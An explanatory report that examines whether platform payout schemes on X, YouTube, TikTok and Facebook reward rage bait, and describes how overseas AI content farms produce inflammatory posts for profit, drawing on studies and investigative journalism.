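In May 2023, TikTok launched a programme in the United States that paid only for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok* (Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales, 2024) compared about 10,000 random videos from the month before the launch with about 10,000 from the month after. The share longer than a minute rose from roughly 0.4% to 1%. But in a separate collection of 1.5 million long videos from 2021 to 2023, the share promoting conspiracy theories stayed close to 0.1% after the programme began.

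People apparently responded quickly to the one thing TikTok openly asked for, while the share of conspiracy videos did not grow. The number of conspiracy videos may still have risen along with the total number of videos. The study is also limited as evidence about provocation. Corso and colleagues identified conspiracy videos by their hashtags, which would miss posters who avoided the obvious ones, and a video can infuriate people without mentioning a conspiracy. They describe their result as a correlation, since other things may have changed on TikTok at the same time.

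Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, found that an increase in advertising led YouTubers to make videos less like other YouTubers' videos, probably to avoid competition. If provocation became very common, the same motive might lead some posters to make calmer material. Payment can also encourage better behaviour when it depends on something other than engagement. In experiments reported in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, people shared a higher proportion of true information when rewards depended on accuracy.

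### Controversial channels and their other income

In *The Monetisation of Toxicity*, Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2024) looked for a link between provocation and money on 20 YouTube channels that users of two Reddit forums had discussed for their involvement in controversies. The channels had between about 10,000 and 34 million subscribers, and had published 16,349 videos with more than 105 million comments. The researchers trained a model to score the toxicity of the comments, then checked whether videos with more toxic comments drew more engagement and showed more signs of making money.

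Videos with more toxic comments had more comments overall but fewer likes, and toxic comments had no clear link with views. These videos also showed fewer signs of making money. Bertaglia and colleagues conclude that controversy may not be a good way for posters to increase their income.

That conclusion does not carry over to engagement payouts, because the researchers had no access to what YouTube paid creators. They instead counted links and keywords in video descriptions that pointed to other income, such as merchandise, sponsorship, paid subscriptions and donations. Videos with none of these could still have earned plenty from ads. Toxicity had no clear link with views, so the study gives little reason to think that videos with toxic comments earned less from ads, unless advertisers avoided them.

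The finding makes sense for the kinds of income it covers. A viewer who comes to jeer still adds a view but is unlikely to buy merchandise, and a sponsor may not want to be associated with an angry audience. Posters who sell things to their audience may therefore have more reason to keep people happy than posters who rely on payouts. Christin finds rage bait particularly common among posters who rely on payouts.

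However, not all hostile channels struggle to sell things. Bertaglia and colleagues cite earlier work by Hua and colleagues, who found that channels associated with the alt-right and the "manosphere" (a loose group of communities often hostile to feminism) used income sources outside YouTube more often than other channels did. Viewers who share a poster's anger may be happy to pay for content that expresses it.

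The statistics also have limits. Toxic comments measure viewers' behavior, and viewers sometimes attack a harmless video because of something its maker did elsewhere. The analysis did not compare videos within the same channel, so differences between channels could explain the results. For instance, one tiny channel had by far the most toxic comments and few links to other income, and the researchers acknowledge that such channels could have considerably influenced the results. The study covered only controversial channels, so it cannot show whether they earn more than uncontroversial ones.

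### When advertisers object

Advertisers discourage provocative content when they refuse to appear beside it. In early 2017, major companies withdrew their ads from YouTube because some had run alongside objectionable videos, which YouTubers called the "Adpocalypse". YouTube responded by changing its ad algorithm and moderation policies. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (2023) explains that sharing ad revenue gives a platform some control over who takes part, because it can exclude people who might harm its reputation.

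Posters who lose ads may also lose views. *The algorithmic dance*, a study of the 2017 episode, points out that a platform has less reason to promote a video that earns it nothing, and suggests that YouTube did treat such videos differently. If so, advertisers' objections would reduce both a provocative poster's views and the rate paid per view. For content that advertisers dislike enough, the pay ratio in the earlier example could easily fall below 1.

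But some posters can earn money elsewhere. *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon*, from the German research institute ZEW, summarises a study of 2.8 million pieces of content on Patreon, where fans pay for subscriptions. ZEW and its academic partners found that YouTubers and their audiences shifted towards Patreon during the Adpocalypse, and that toxicity there then increased. Some of that hostility may have moved from YouTube, in which case a fall in toxicity on YouTube would overstate the benefit.

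Advertisers probably restrain some payout schemes more than others. On YouTube, their objections directly reduce what an ordinary video earns. On Facebook, those objections may affect a poster's pay only if Meta builds them into its rules or payout formula. On X, a post that advertisers would avoid can still attract views from paying subscribers. Advertisers also tend to worry about hate, obscenity and graphic violence, so they are less likely to object to milder rage bait, such as a deliberately ruined recipe or a smug opinion about other people's children.

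## Can a platform fix this by changing what it pays for?

A platform could probably reduce provocation by paying less for it, but companies have mostly aimed their payment rules at copying, fraud and false claims. X has revised its rules many times since 2023, and people can still earn more by provoking others as long as the material is original. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of how provocative X's posts were before and after any of these changes. The evidence is mostly the rules and what posters and executives say about them.

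### How X has changed its payouts

| Date | Change | Problem behind it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | X starts sharing revenue from ads in the replies to a post | None; X wanted to help people earn a living there |
| October 2023 | Posts corrected by a Community Note earn nothing | False claims |
| November 2024 | Pay depends on engagement from subscribers instead of ads | Probably the loss of advertisers |
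| January 2026 | Only subscribers' views in the home feed count, and the pool of money more than doubles | Groups trading replies |
| March 2026 | 90-day suspension for undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict | Fake war footage |
| March 2026 (paused) | More weight for engagement from the poster's home region | Foreign accounts posing as American |
| April 2026 | Lower pay for aggregators and habitual clickbait | Copied posts crowding out their authors |
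| September 2026 | Original Content Rewards replaces the whole scheme | Copying and low-effort posts |

X's 2023 scheme gave people a reason to start arguments. The ads ran among the replies to a post, as TechSpot reported, so a post had to draw people into its replies to earn much. Posters also needed 15 million views in three months, according to YugaTech's *X (formerly Twitter) launches ads revenue sharing program for creators*. X later lowered this to 5 million, which made the payouts available to many more people.

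That October, X owner Elon Musk announced that posts corrected by a Community Note would no longer earn ad revenue (Hetzner, 2023). This made some falsehoods less profitable, but a note cannot correct an insult or an opinion. X also displays a note only when contributors with opposing political views agree on it. Social Media Today cites a Bloomberg analysis that found fewer than 10% of proposed notes ever appear. Many of the others may have been unnecessary, but posts that divide people politically are probably among the hardest to correct.

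In November 2024, X stopped basing creators' pay on ads. The Washington Times (2024) reported that X put up to 25% of its subscription revenue into the scheme, and Net Influencer's *X Ditches Ad-Based Creator Pay For Engagement* reported that it paid people when subscribers replied to, reposted or liked their posts. A record number of brands were then planning to spend less on X, and Tubefilter's *Advertisers don’t want to give X money* (2024) suggests that X was preparing for them to leave. The change weakened advertisers' influence over what posters earned, and a furious reply from a subscriber now counted towards the poster's pay. Nairametrics (2024) predicted that people would post more to spark debate and provoke responses, but nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

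In January 2026, X stopped paying for replies and began basing payouts only on subscribers' views in the home feed. Groups on the messaging app Telegram had been gaming the scheme, and Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, blamed them for about half of all reply spam (PPC Land, 2026). The change made trading replies less useful. But a post that started a fight would still have reached more home feeds and earned more, unless X had already stopped its ranking algorithm from favouring posts that seemed likely to draw replies.

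X also more than doubled the payout pool, which probably raised the payment per view. It offered a further $1 million for the top long article by an American user, judged mainly on views. X excluded hateful and manipulative entries, but a single prize of that size gives people a strong reason to try to reach as many people as possible.

The March 2026 rule on war footage is narrow. X suspends people from payouts for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made them, and permanently if they do it again. The rule doesn't apply to disclosed AI videos, however inflammatory they are.

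Later that month, Bier announced that X would give more weight to engagement from a poster's own region. Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy to deter users pretending to be Americans* (2026) reports that in late 2025, X started to show where accounts were based, revealing that dozens of popular accounts that posted pro-Trump commentary were in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria. Bier said these posters could keep commenting on American politics, but "We just won't send money overseas for that content." Musk paused the plan the same day, before it took effect. Social Media Today attributes this to complaints from several of his favourite users.

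The plan might have reduced one source of political provocation. It would also have cut pay much more for people who posted for a foreign audience than for those who posted for their neighbours, so researchers could have compared how the two groups responded.

In April, Bier said X had reduced aggregators' payouts "to 60%" and would reduce them by another 20% in the next payment cycle. Some outlets reported a 60% cut, which would be much larger. X also gave some of the money to the original authors and planned a permanent deduction for "habitual bait posters" who put "BREAKING" on every post.

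These cuts made copying less profitable, but the cut for aggregators did not depend on the tone of their posts. If an aggregator's angry posts earned twice as much as its mild ones before the cut, they would still earn twice as much afterwards. And if a copied post was rage bait, the money X redirected went to its original author.

Bier promised that X would "never infringe on speech or reach", so penalised posts could still spread. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that X was punishing behaviour its own scheme had encouraged by requiring millions of views just to qualify. It adds that X had not publicly defined clickbait or said whether it would penalise single posts or whole accounts. Posters who can't tell which posts cost them money have little chance to learn from the penalty.

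### Does the new programme still reward provocation?

*One of X's most notorious ragebaiters* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that X ended the old scheme on 7 September 2026 and called it "misaligned". Roytburg takes the change as an admission that payments had shaped what people posted and had encouraged provocation and aggregation. Such an admission would be some evidence of this, because X has better data on it than anyone. But X has been much clearer about copying than about provocation. *X creates a new revenue model for creators* reports that X would not confirm to Digiday what kind of content it wanted to discourage.

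Original Content Rewards weakens some of the incentives to provoke. X counts each subscriber only once per post, so people who keep returning to an argument don't increase the payout. X also reviews every application and can turn away accounts known for rage bait.

The main incentive remains, because pay still rises with the number of subscribers who see a post. In its rules, X describes commentary as "at the heart of X" and counts reactions to the news as original, so a post that insults a group in the poster's own words counts as original too. X also excludes posts that are "potentially harmful to viewers", which could in principle cover a lot of rage bait, but the rules do not define the phrase. If X divides a fixed sum among posters, excluding aggregators would leave more money for people who write their own provocations.

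One useful test case is Robby Lefkowitz, who started an account called Murray Hill Guy in June 2024, when he was bored at work. X has paid him a little under $80,000. He told Roytburg that he stands by about 80% of his posts and that the other 20% are meant to "get the people going". He often posts recordings of women's dating profiles or TikTok videos and asks his followers to comment on the women's appearance. His most successful post got more than 50 million views. It was a screenshot of a woman cancelling a date with a man who wouldn't say whether he had voted for the New York politician Zohran Mamdani.

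X admitted Lefkowitz to the new programme on the first day, though some of his habits seem to conflict with its rules. He asks followers to comment on a stranger, which comes close to the repeated requests for engagement that X forbids. He also admits that he invented a dating story and attached a real woman's photo to it, which is arguably misleading. He says X has never contacted him about breaking a rule. Either X does not think its rules exclude this material, or its reviewers did not look closely. X did not respond to Roytburg's requests for comment.

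His admission to the new programme shows that a record of deliberate provocation does not disqualify a poster, but it leaves open how much X will pay him. He had probably not received a payment when Roytburg's article appeared, because the programme had opened only five days earlier and X pays every two weeks. X could still refuse to count views of his worst posts.

Lefkowitz also had other reasons to continue. He sells coaching, and the prediction market Polymarket once paid him $1,500 for a single post. He says he has typically earned $3,000 to $10,000 a month on X. Even $3,000 a month for 27 months would come to $81,000, slightly more than the total he reports, so he probably earned little in the early months. He may have developed much of his style before the payments became substantial.

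Other posters told Roytburg that they earned well with less controversy. They and Lefkowitz said payments did not create their urge to post, although the payments did help change what appeared on X.

### Posters in Nigeria

The same payout is worth more where incomes are lower, so payments from X might change behaviour more in poorer countries. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* (2026) describes people who post controversial opinions about marriage, ethnic loyalties or the news to draw angry replies from subscribers. Others charged as little as 3,000 naira (a few US dollars) for courses that taught people to reply to one another's posts in organised groups, or to copy more than 100 videos or news updates a day.

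X's changes probably affected these methods differently. Reply groups became less useful when X stopped paying for replies, and the April cuts and the originality rule made copying less profitable. The new programme also doesn't pay for posts that are only about how to make money from it. But a Nigerian poster who writes an original, infuriating opinion about marriage can still qualify if enough subscribers see it.

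Techpoint Africa puts the rate before the 2026 cuts at roughly $8.50 per million subscriber views. At that rate, Lefkowitz's most popular post would have earned only about $425, even if all 50 million of its views had come from subscribers. He says his next payment was "in the thousands". Other posts could have contributed, but X may also have paid quite different rates in different countries or at different times. X confirmed in January 2026 that views by people on more expensive subscriptions are worth more.

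The report from Nigeria is weaker evidence than the interview with Lefkowitz. Techpoint Africa produced it with the help of AI, and it quotes no named poster. According to the report, Grok, X's AI system, flagged nearly 80% of Nigerian posters for manipulation in February 2026, and many then lost their expected payments. That could mean manipulation was extremely common, or that X penalised many honest people.

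Testimony is still useful because posters can reveal intentions that a text classifier cannot detect. Someone's statement that they provoke people on purpose and think it pays is good evidence of deliberate rage bait. It's much weaker evidence that the money caused it, since posters may not know what they would have written without pay. They may also be wrong about what pays, as the users of the Japanese question-and-answer site seem to have been. Journalists look for notorious accounts, so their interviews cannot show how common this behaviour is.

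### Meta and YouTube

Meta's rules address provocation more directly than X's because they reduce payment for inflammatory treatment of immigration. They lower the pay ratio in the earlier worked example only if Meta enforces them. If inflammatory posts would otherwise earn twice as much as others, and Meta withholds payment from one in ten of them, they still earn 1.8 times as much on average.

The Australian investigation of August 2026 suggests that enforcement was poor. *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Facebook had been paying Hugo Lennon, described as a white nationalist with ties to neo-Nazi groups, since September 2025. Since November, it had also been paying the page of The Noticer, a white supremacist website that X had banned under its policy on hateful profiles. Both seem to have stayed in the programme for months, even though it is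 invitation-only and Meta could have checked them before letting them in.

Nobody outside Meta seems to know how much these accounts earned, or whether Meta reduced the pay for particular posts. The investigation looked for failures, so it can't show how often Meta enforces its rules correctly. Facebook paid nearly $3 billion to 16 million accounts in 2025, an average of less than $190 each, so carefully reviewing every account could cost a substantial part of what Meta pays out.

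Victoire Rio directs What to Fix, a non-profit that keeps a searchable archive of the accounts Meta pays. Rio argues that Meta has a direct commercial relationship with these posters and could therefore be held partly liable for what they post. Legal liability would give Meta a stronger reason to enforce its rules, though it might also lead the company to drop posters who are merely controversial.

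YouTube's best-known recent rule change came in July 2025, when it updated its payment policy to better identify mass-produced and repetitive videos. The update doesn't address how videos make viewers feel. It could reduce the amount of rage bait if people were making it in bulk, but it doesn't cover a carefully made video that insults a group, for which YouTube relies on its separate advertiser-friendly rules.

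Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published policies of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly addressed AI-generated content, mostly through existing content rules and disclosure requirements, but few of them dealt with payment. Some networks of accounts now use AI to evade rules on originality.

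### Paying for something other than views

A platform could also stop tying pay to attention. In November 2026, X began a small trial called the Video Kickstart Bonus (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches new bonus program for video creators*). Invited posters earn a bonus if they post 15 original short videos on 15 different days within about a month. The bonus itself does not reward provocation, because a calm video counts as much as an infuriating one.

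People might post 15 careless videos just to earn the bonus. The trial also does not replace payment for views, because X fast-tracks participants into Original Content Rewards. They could earn the bonus for posting and then earn more if their videos provoke people.

Hutchinson describes Original Content Rewards as paying a percentage of the revenue from ads shown with a post, but X mentions only subscribers' views in its rules. If ad revenue affects what individual posts earn, advertisers may have regained some of the influence they lost in 2024.

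### The missing before-and-after comparison

The figures that come closest to showing whether pay changes reduce provocation either do not isolate the effect of pay or do not measure provocation. Social Media Today reports that people made about 350 million posts a day on X in 2026, down from 500 million in 2023. Other things also changed over those years, and the totals do not show whether the lost posts were angry, copied or neither.

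Meta's figures have a similar problem. The company said that people spent about twice as long watching original reels in the second half of 2025 as in the same period of 2024, but an original reel can also be rage bait. Social Media Today attributes the increase to Instagram's decision to recommend fewer reposts, which changed the reach of posts rather than the pay for them.

Bier says X reduced rage bait by an order of magnitude, but he also refers to a change in ranking. If his claim is roughly right, changing which posts people see may reduce rage bait more than changing what creators earn per view, at least on X. X has not published the data behind the claim.

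Even with full access to X's posts, researchers would find it hard to separate the effects of the 2026 changes. X announced several within four months, most applied to every poster in the programme at once, and the company was adjusting its ranking algorithm in the same year. Original Content Rewards might be easier to study, because X reviews applications individually. Researchers could follow the tone of posts by applicants X narrowly accepted and compare it with the tone of posts by those it narrowly rejected, but they would need X's records of who applied and why it rejected some of them.

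## How do AI content farms tune their output to payouts?

AI content farms, which use generative AI to produce posts in bulk for money, seem to work mostly by trial and error. Operators post about various topics, then make more posts about the ones that get the most views. If an inflammatory topic gets the most views, they produce inflammatory posts, in some cases apparently without reading them. Journalists and researchers have documented each step, but nobody seems to have measured how much this process adds to the inflammatory content that people see.

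*Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describes 128 Facebook pages and groups linked to an operation in Sri Lanka. Together they had 1.6 million followers and members, though that figure probably counts some people more than once. More than 90% of the pages and groups carried posts about migration to the UK, and these posts were overwhelmingly negative.

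The other case is a man in Pakistan who ran a Facebook page called Britain Today, with 192,000 followers. Posts on his accounts included calls to deport all Muslims from the UK. He is a devout Muslim and runs other accounts that share verses from the Quran. He says in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) that the page earned him around $1,500 a month. Over a year, that would be more than 90 times what Facebook paid the average account in 2025.

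### From a trending topic to a finished post

The Pakistani operator sent reporters one of the YouTube tutorials he had learned from. In it, the presenter asks Google's chatbot, Gemini, for trending news and gets a summary of the latest events in the US-Iran war. The presenter pastes the summary into CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company, which turns the text into a video. ChatGPT then makes the thumbnail, the still image people see before they click, so no step requires the presenter to know anything about the war.

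The operator said that he speaks little English and does not follow current affairs. "I haven't even looked at what is being said in the videos," he told reporters in Urdu. One video, which drew about 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram, showed a fake Keir Starmer in Islamic dress using a racist term for Pakistanis. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism thinks he is unlikely to have missed the many visual clues. He also had reason to play down what he knew, because one of the reporters was a British Muslim. But he could have run the page without understanding the videos, since he could see from the view counts which posts to repeat.

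Chatbots can also suggest the subject. A BBC investigation into fake images of Holocaust victims found a tutorial in which the presenter asked a chatbot for historical events to post about, and its answers included the Holocaust. Many of the images came from people in Pakistan, who published the fake photographs with made-up stories, such as one about a baby left on the train tracks outside a concentration camp. Some history pages posted more than 50 times a day. The images distressed survivors and their families. They were designed to move readers rather than anger them, but the same method works for any strong reaction.

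Some operators add a human presenter. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes about a dozen YouTube channels where actors read scripts that seem to be at least partly written by a language model. Most of the videos attacked prominent Democrats, and together they drew 45 million views. Seven of the channels used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold." Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, believes the operators used real people to avoid YouTube's AI labels.

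One actor said he was hired through Casgains, a company run by Caleb Chan, a recent economics and politics graduate. Chan's companies had advertised for presenters, in one case offering $26 a video. Chan says his company Virelox employs more than 50 people, accepts no political sponsorship and does not use AI-generated presenters.

Operators also choose which country to write for. Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani man who lives on payments from social media, told the BBC that Western views are worth about eight times as much per post as Asian ones. If he is right, that would help explain why people in Pakistan and Sri Lanka post about British immigration. Rahman does not make Holocaust images, but he belongs to the same Facebook groups as people who do, and he did not know what the word "Holocaust" meant when the BBC first asked him.

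People who live in the West can earn the higher rate without disguising where they are. *Creator Says AI-Generated Facebook Posts Bring In $10K A Month* (Michelle, 2026) describes a poster in Mississippi who says he earns $10,000 a month by using AI to help write fictional stories meant to spark outrage. Like most of the earnings in these cases, the figure is self-reported.

### Reading the numbers and copying what worked

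On 13 September 2025, up to 150,000 people attended Unite the Kingdom, a far-right rally in London. That day, according to ISD, the Sri Lankan operator asked collaborators who managed his "UK pages" to report their reach, and remarked, "10k likes in just one–two hours." A post about the rally became the network's most viewed, with 8.3 million views.

Tani found a more systematic version of this in a Casgains-branded dashboard, which tracked the performance of several of the YouTube channels and labelled them "anti-Dem". It showed that one channel's audience was 80% male and 80% over 55. Chan also wrote on X that he had tested having 26 accounts post the same hashtag within ten minutes. He said that he ran the test nine times and that the algorithm treated the hashtag as breaking news. The test concerned the ranking algorithm rather than the payout, and Chan was promoting his own business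 when he reported it.

Operators were already copying successful posts before video generators became good. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes a Hindi tutorial whose presenter scrolls through Facebook pages, points to AI images with many likes, and tells viewers to make similar ones. The presenter recommends, for example, a starving man covered in insects because he says Indian audiences are "very emotional," and houses shaped like giraffes and roosters because they attract American traffic, which pays well.

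The same method can produce harmless content. A maker of AI cat videos told Michigan Public (2025) that his earnings jumped in May because he added characters from a popular meme, such as a dancer with a coffee cup for a head.

Operators who post whatever earns the most, rather than what they believe, should sometimes change subject or even switch sides, and several have. One page in the Sri Lankan network had belonged to a Mexican church before it suddenly began posting AI-generated anti-migrant content. The BBC's Marianna Spring found other pages that had moved from American themes such as "Make America Great Again" to British immigration. Some pages in both investigations occasionally posted in support of migrants. ISD takes this as a sign of a commercial motive, and Spring, in *Anti-immigration AI videos traced to overseas fakers, BBC finds*, describes it as experimenting.

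A presenter called "Felmon" attacked Donald Trump on a YouTube channel linked to the ones that Tani investigated. The channel stopped posting in May 2026, after fewer of its videos had become popular. A few weeks later the same man appeared on a pro-Trump channel, criticising Democrats. Chan denies any connection with the second channel, and an actor for hire may simply have found another client.

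*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows the indifference to politics more clearly. The researchers followed 340 Facebook pages, mostly operated from Vietnam, that reused the same invented story for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties.

Other changes of subject are harder to interpret. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) covers 26 channels. Several concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then turned to Ukraine at about the same time, and some later moved to Iran. The researchers consider this consistent with operators testing which themes draw the most engagement. The channels may also have been following the news, as DFRLab acknowledges that many of the topics tracked real events.

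After the Iran war began, pages similar to the Sri Lankan ones started to carry posts asking whether Britain should produce its own fuel. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* counts at least 64,000 likes and 13,000 comments on such posts. Fuel prices had risen sharply, so the operators may have chosen the topic because it was popular rather than because it would make people angriest.

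Researchers have not published a record of how each kind of post performed and what the operator produced next in any of these cases. Without one, nobody can tell whether the managers of the Sri Lankan pages returned to attacking migrants because the sympathetic posts failed or because they had already learned that attacks were supposed to work.

### Teaching the method

The managers could have learned this from a course. ISD traced the Sri Lankan network to an "online academy" whose training videos featured some of the network's pages. The operator shows students in the videos how to pick a target audience, find trending news with ChatGPT and make AI content about it. He says that political niches have the most potential to go viral quickly. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* identifies him as Geeth Sooriyapura, who claims to have earned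 $300,000 from Facebook pages. DeSmog reports that he has said he targets "old people" because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants". He denied responsibility for the pages about fuel, although one of them had appeared in his tutorials.

Some operators learn the business from others, so they do not have to discover for themselves that provocation earns money. The Pakistani operator paid people to teach him how to earn money on Facebook, and says he now teaches students for free. According to posts the BBC found, people also sell or rent pages that already have followers, so a beginner can start with an audience.

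Courses can also survive the removal of the accounts. Chan wrote that he had lost 95% of his channels in January, but that no single problem would bring the business down. Tani and Massara (2026) report in *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* that YouTube later acted against accounts named in Tani's article. Facebook removed the pages about fuel that DeSmog identified, but similar ones soon appeared.

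The advice in these courses may be wrong. Sooriyapura's academy claims that AI-generated reels go viral up to ten times faster than other content, but it has an interest in making AI content sound profitable because it can earn money from lessons even if its students earn none from their posts. If the advice is wrong, many people may produce inflammatory posts that earn them little, much as users of the Japanese question-and-answer site became more toxic while earning fewer tokens.

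The Sri Lankan network's results are inconclusive. Its most viewed post used material from a real rally, but its most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, received 123,000 likes, more than its seventh most liked post of any kind. Advertising also complicates the comparison. Of the network's 89 pages, 56 bought ads on Meta's platforms, so some of the attention may have been paid for, and the operators learn less from paid attention about what people would have chosen to watch.

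### Cheap posts and cheap tests

AI makes all content cheaper to produce, so the lower cost doesn't necessarily increase the share that is inflammatory. In this invented example, an operator can post about pets, nostalgia or immigration, and each topic reliably earns the amount shown below.

| Topic | Earnings per post | Profit if a post costs $5 to make | Profit if a post costs $0.20 to make |
|---|---|---|---|
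| Pets | $2 | −$3.00 | $1.80 |
| Nostalgia | $3 | −$2.00 | $2.80 |
| Immigration | $6 | $1.00 | $5.80 |

If a post costs $5 to make, only immigration posts make a profit. At 20 cents, all three topics do, so people who like making pet videos can now afford to. Cheaper production increases the number of posts on every topic, but it doesn't by itself increase the share about immigration. In this example, that share could fall from all the posts to a third of them if operators divide their effort evenly.

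The share of posts about immigration rises when operators compare what each topic earns. Suppose an operator has time for 300 posts. They earn $1,100 if split evenly across topics and $1,800 if all are about immigration. Production costs $60 either way, so posting only about immigration raises the operator's profit by $700.

An operator who doesn't know which topic earns the most can find out by making ten posts about each. These 30 posts earn $110. At the old cost of $5 a post, the test would lose $40, and the operator would need another 40 immigration posts to recover it. At 20 cents a post, the test makes a profit of $104. If the operator then makes the other 270 posts about immigration, all 300 posts earn $1,730, only $70 less than if the operator had known the best topic from the start. AI can therefore indirectly increase the share of inflammatory posts by lowering the cost of finding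 out which topic earns the most.

Real tests are much noisier than this. One pet video might earn more than 100 others put together, so with only ten posts per topic, the wrong topic could easily look the most profitable. Cheap production helps here too by letting an operator run a larger test.

The example also leaves out competition for attention. If thousands of operators choose immigration, they compete for the same readers and each post earns less. Once another immigration post would earn less than $3, the operator should switch to nostalgia. An operator who changes topic may therefore be avoiding competition rather than looking for more provocative material. Enforcement could also prompt the switch if Meta's restrictions on inflammatory immigration posts cut their earnings by more than half.

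No study seems to have measured earnings by topic in the way the example assumes. Operators disagree about what works best. Sooriyapura's academy recommends politics, Rahman calls history a reliable source of traffic, and the Hindi tutorial recommends poverty and strange houses. Different topics may suit different audiences, or operators may recommend whatever worked for them. If several topics pay about equally well, testing would spread AI content across all of them instead of pushing it towards outrage.

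### Other ways to earn from provocation

Many of these operations don't depend on engagement payouts alone, and some may not receive them at all. The 340 pages that Lavigne and colleagues studied sent readers to websites full of invented news and earned money from the ads there. The researchers checked 5,894 posts from the network's Canadian news pages and found that 54% were false or unsupported. Even if Facebook stopped paying such pages, their operators would still have a reason to post inflammatory content.

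DFRLab saw ads on the YouTube channels, which suggests that YouTube considered the videos suitable for advertising, but the researchers could not determine whether the operators received any of the ad revenue.

Some TikTok posters earn commission on goods. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) identifies 11 accounts that posted racist AI videos and ran shops selling products such as phone accessories and energy drinks. Several of the videos showed attacks on migrants in small boats. TikTok said three of the accounts had made sales. Other accounts sold courses or received payments from CapCut for popular video templates.

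AI content farms can also have political funding or motives. Danny Bones is an AI-generated rapper whose videos target Muslims and have drawn millions of views. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) reports that the group behind him also made campaign content for the party Advance UK, which paid for it.

Spring interviewed people with both kinds of motive. One person whom Instagram pays said, "I mostly post to get a reaction for the sake of engagement". Two people behind an account with more than 20 million views said they did not earn money from it and wanted to warn voters about the future. The account showed British cities in 2050 full of rubbish and people in Islamic dress. Neither viewers nor a researcher could have distinguished the two motives from the posts alone.

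### How common is AI content?

Several studies have measured how much AI-made content appears on social media, but none measured how much of it was inflammatory. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. People who did not know how the posts were labelled judged whether the images were AI-made. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) covers posts on X about the US election. Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, set up one new account each on TikTok and YouTube and counted how many of the first 500 videos each received were "AI slop", its term for low-quality AI-made videos.

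| Study | What it counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | TikTok search results, June 2025 | About 25% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | Instagram search results, June 2025 | Under 5% |
| *Synthetic Politics* | Election posts on X | 12% of images, about 1% of texts |
| Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* | First 500 videos shown to one new TikTok account | 59% |
| Kapwing | First 500 videos shown to one new YouTube Shorts account | 21% |

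These figures measure different things. A new account has no history, so TikTok shows it generally popular videos. An established user might see much less AI content or much more. Kapwing also counted videos with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers, according to Net Influencer, whereas Stanusch and colleagues looked only at images. Their method would miss a video of an actor reading an AI-written script.

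AI content was most common in topics that are not especially political. Shopifreaks' *TikTok serves three times as much AI slop as YouTube* (2026) reports that children's content had the highest share, at 57%, in Kapwing's larger sample of more than 10,000 TikTok videos. Science, health and history were each at around a third. Stanusch and colleagues found AI images in 18–40% of TikTok results for history, depending on the country and date, compared with 6–28% for Trump and Zelensky. Much of the political material was satire, such as politicians shown as toddlers. Some was more worrying, including a fake explosion that another user had reposted as real footage from Iran.

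A small number of accounts seem to produce most of this content. On X, 10% of the people who shared images were responsible for 80% of the AI-made ones. On TikTok, Stanusch and colleagues found 140 different AI videos, 121 of which came from what they call "agentic AI accounts". They describe these accounts as using automation to test what engages people, but they put an account in this category if its ten most recent posts all used AI images. That is good evidence that the account specialised in AI content, but much weaker evidence that it was testing what engages people.

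### How far do the posts travel?

AI videos in the TikTok search results were shared about 1.15 times as often as other videos. The academy claimed a tenfold advantage, but in speed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Search results also leave out most of the videos that failed, so the sharing figure doesn't show how an average AI video performs.

The largest view totals come from lists of successful channels. The 26 YouTube channels in DFRLab's study had more than 1.8 billion views, and Indicator counted over 1.7 billion for 24 channels devoted mainly to AI-generated legal and police videos. In January 2026, YouTube removed 16 channels with a combined total of nearly five billion views, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*.

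These are lifetime totals, which can include views from before a channel used AI. One channel accounts for more than half of the views in DFRLab's study, and the researchers suspect that operators had taken over some older channels. The totals are also a poor guide to typical posts. The Vietnamese-run pages published 355,296 posts from the start of 2025 and received more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 per post. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 380,000 reactions to just over 100 posts from another set of pages run mainly from Vietnam, more than ten times as many per post. But fact-checkers are more likely to notice posts that have already spread.

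Even so, a few posts reach people who can spread them much further. The accounts of two Reform UK politicians shared content from the Sri Lankan network. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) reports that in January 2026, Donald Trump posted two clips from a YouTube account that falsely said Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California.

The way researchers find these operations also affects how inflammatory AI content appears to be. ISD discovered the Sri Lankan network while monitoring hate speech against migrants, then looked for pages connected to the ones it had found. That search was likely to turn up pages about migration, and a search that started from cat videos would turn up very different pages. The 90% figure therefore describes one network, not AI content farms in general.

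## What does a language model learn when an audience's attention is its reward?

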